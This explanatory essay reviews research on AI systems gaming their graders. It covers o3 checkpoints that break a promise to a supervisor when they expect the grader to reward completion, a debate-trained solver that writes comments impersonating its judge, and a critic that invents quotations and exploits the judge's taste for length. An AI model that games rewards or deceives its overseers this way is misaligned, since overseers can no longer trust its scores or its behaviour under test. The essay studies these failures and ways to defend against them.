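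Ordinary testing wouldn't have predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference model, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a four-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, yet they behaved very differently once a system trained against them. A company therefore has to let a system try to manipulate a judge to find out how well the judge resists manipulation.

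### Systems that look for the grader

A system may find a grader's weak point by trial and error, without any notion of a grader. It may also learn to work out what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this second behavior *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measured it in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

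The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 earlier.

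On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied. A model with safety training might behave differently. But if a system follows the grader, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what it will do when it predicts that nobody is grading, or when it has learned that the grader has a blind spot.

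### Training with an opponent

If a system keeps finding new ways to fool a judge, the judge may need help from something that keeps finding new faults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards.

One debater, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and a second, Bob, criticises her solution. Both are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model with different instructions, and each can reason privately before writing. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Training updates the debaters but not the judge, which could solve about 67% of the problems by itself.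 Alice's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For comparison, the researchers trained Alice with the judge alone. Alice's rewards kept rising, but true accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

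With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near its peak, while training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The stability is more useful, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

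The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked it sooner, and one critique from Bob gave less protection. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for much of the judge's lost ability, bringing her accuracy almost back to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique.

### Bob manipulates the judge too

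Bob's incentives are no better than Alice's. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in such runs. The team had to limit Bob's visible critiques to 50 to 150 words, though not his private reasoning. Even then, he used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. He invented quotations when arguing before the weakened judge. Telling him to admit when Alice was right made no lasting difference, because attacking her earned him more reward.

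Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind Bob lying as long as Alice improves, since they keep only her first answer when the system is deployed. They worry more that the word limit prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error. The judge can also be hard to persuade of the truth. When the researchers rewarded Bob for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, he learned slowly, although he could learn to recognise wrong solutions himself.

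All the tasks resembled competition mathematics, in which each problem has one correct final answer. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one when the question is a matter of judgement. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

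### Would a more intelligent grader be enough?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. If they are right, a grader needs more than to be better than the system at every skill. It could still make some kind of mistake, and thousands of rounds of training would lead the system to it. Liu and colleagues' results fit this, since judges larger than the systems they trained also failed. But a larger model isn't necessarily better at every skill, and nobody has tested the conjecture on a grader that is.

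The most reliable grader in the DeepMind experiment was an answer key, which has no intelligence. Alice could raise her score against it only by getting more final answers right. She could still reach a right answer by bad reasoning, which the key couldn't detect. A grader is safe to optimise against only to the extent that its score matches what people want, and making the grader more capable helps when it brings the two closer.

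The weakest-skill argument therefore supports a demanding threshold more than it supports dominance. In the toy example, the grader can write less confidently than the system, as long as it stops giving credit for confidence and has no other weakness that is as easy to exploit. This still requires the grader to meet many minimums, and the list can grow as the system becomes more inventive.

### Moving the weak point

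One way to keep up with an overseer's weak points is to train an opponent alongside the system. Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn during training worked no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. The evidence is mixed, though. Kenton and colleagues also cite experiments by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. In those experiments, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

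Developers can also change the checks. Suppose they notice and repair the grader's weakness on confident answers, where it rejected 40% of mistakes. The system will then move to the next weakness, long answers, but the grader rejects 70% of mistakes there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating an incomplete goal over time can lead to better results than setting it once. But somebody has to notice each new weakness, and a badly placed check can teach concealment, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did.

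Detecting that a system is exploiting its overseer's weak points requires a measurement that isn't used in the reward. Zhou used known answers that neither the judge nor the system saw. When there are no known answers, experts could grade a sample of the system's outputs, with their grades kept out of training.

The last option is to optimise less. In one of Zhou's experiments, which involved no training, a judge chose the program it rated highest from a set of candidates. When the set grew from one candidate to 16, the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%, but the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and this true success rate grew from 20 percentage points to 59. Nearly all the extra selection went into finding programs that the judge would accept.

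Stopping early has the same appeal, but finding the right moment takes a lot of expert grading. In the DeepMind experiment, a developer who stopped training with the lone judge at exactly the right moment would have ended only two points behind debate. If experts graded 200 new answers at each check, chance alone would often move the measured accuracy by four or five points. They would need to grade about 1,000 each time to detect a five-point fall with reasonable confidence.
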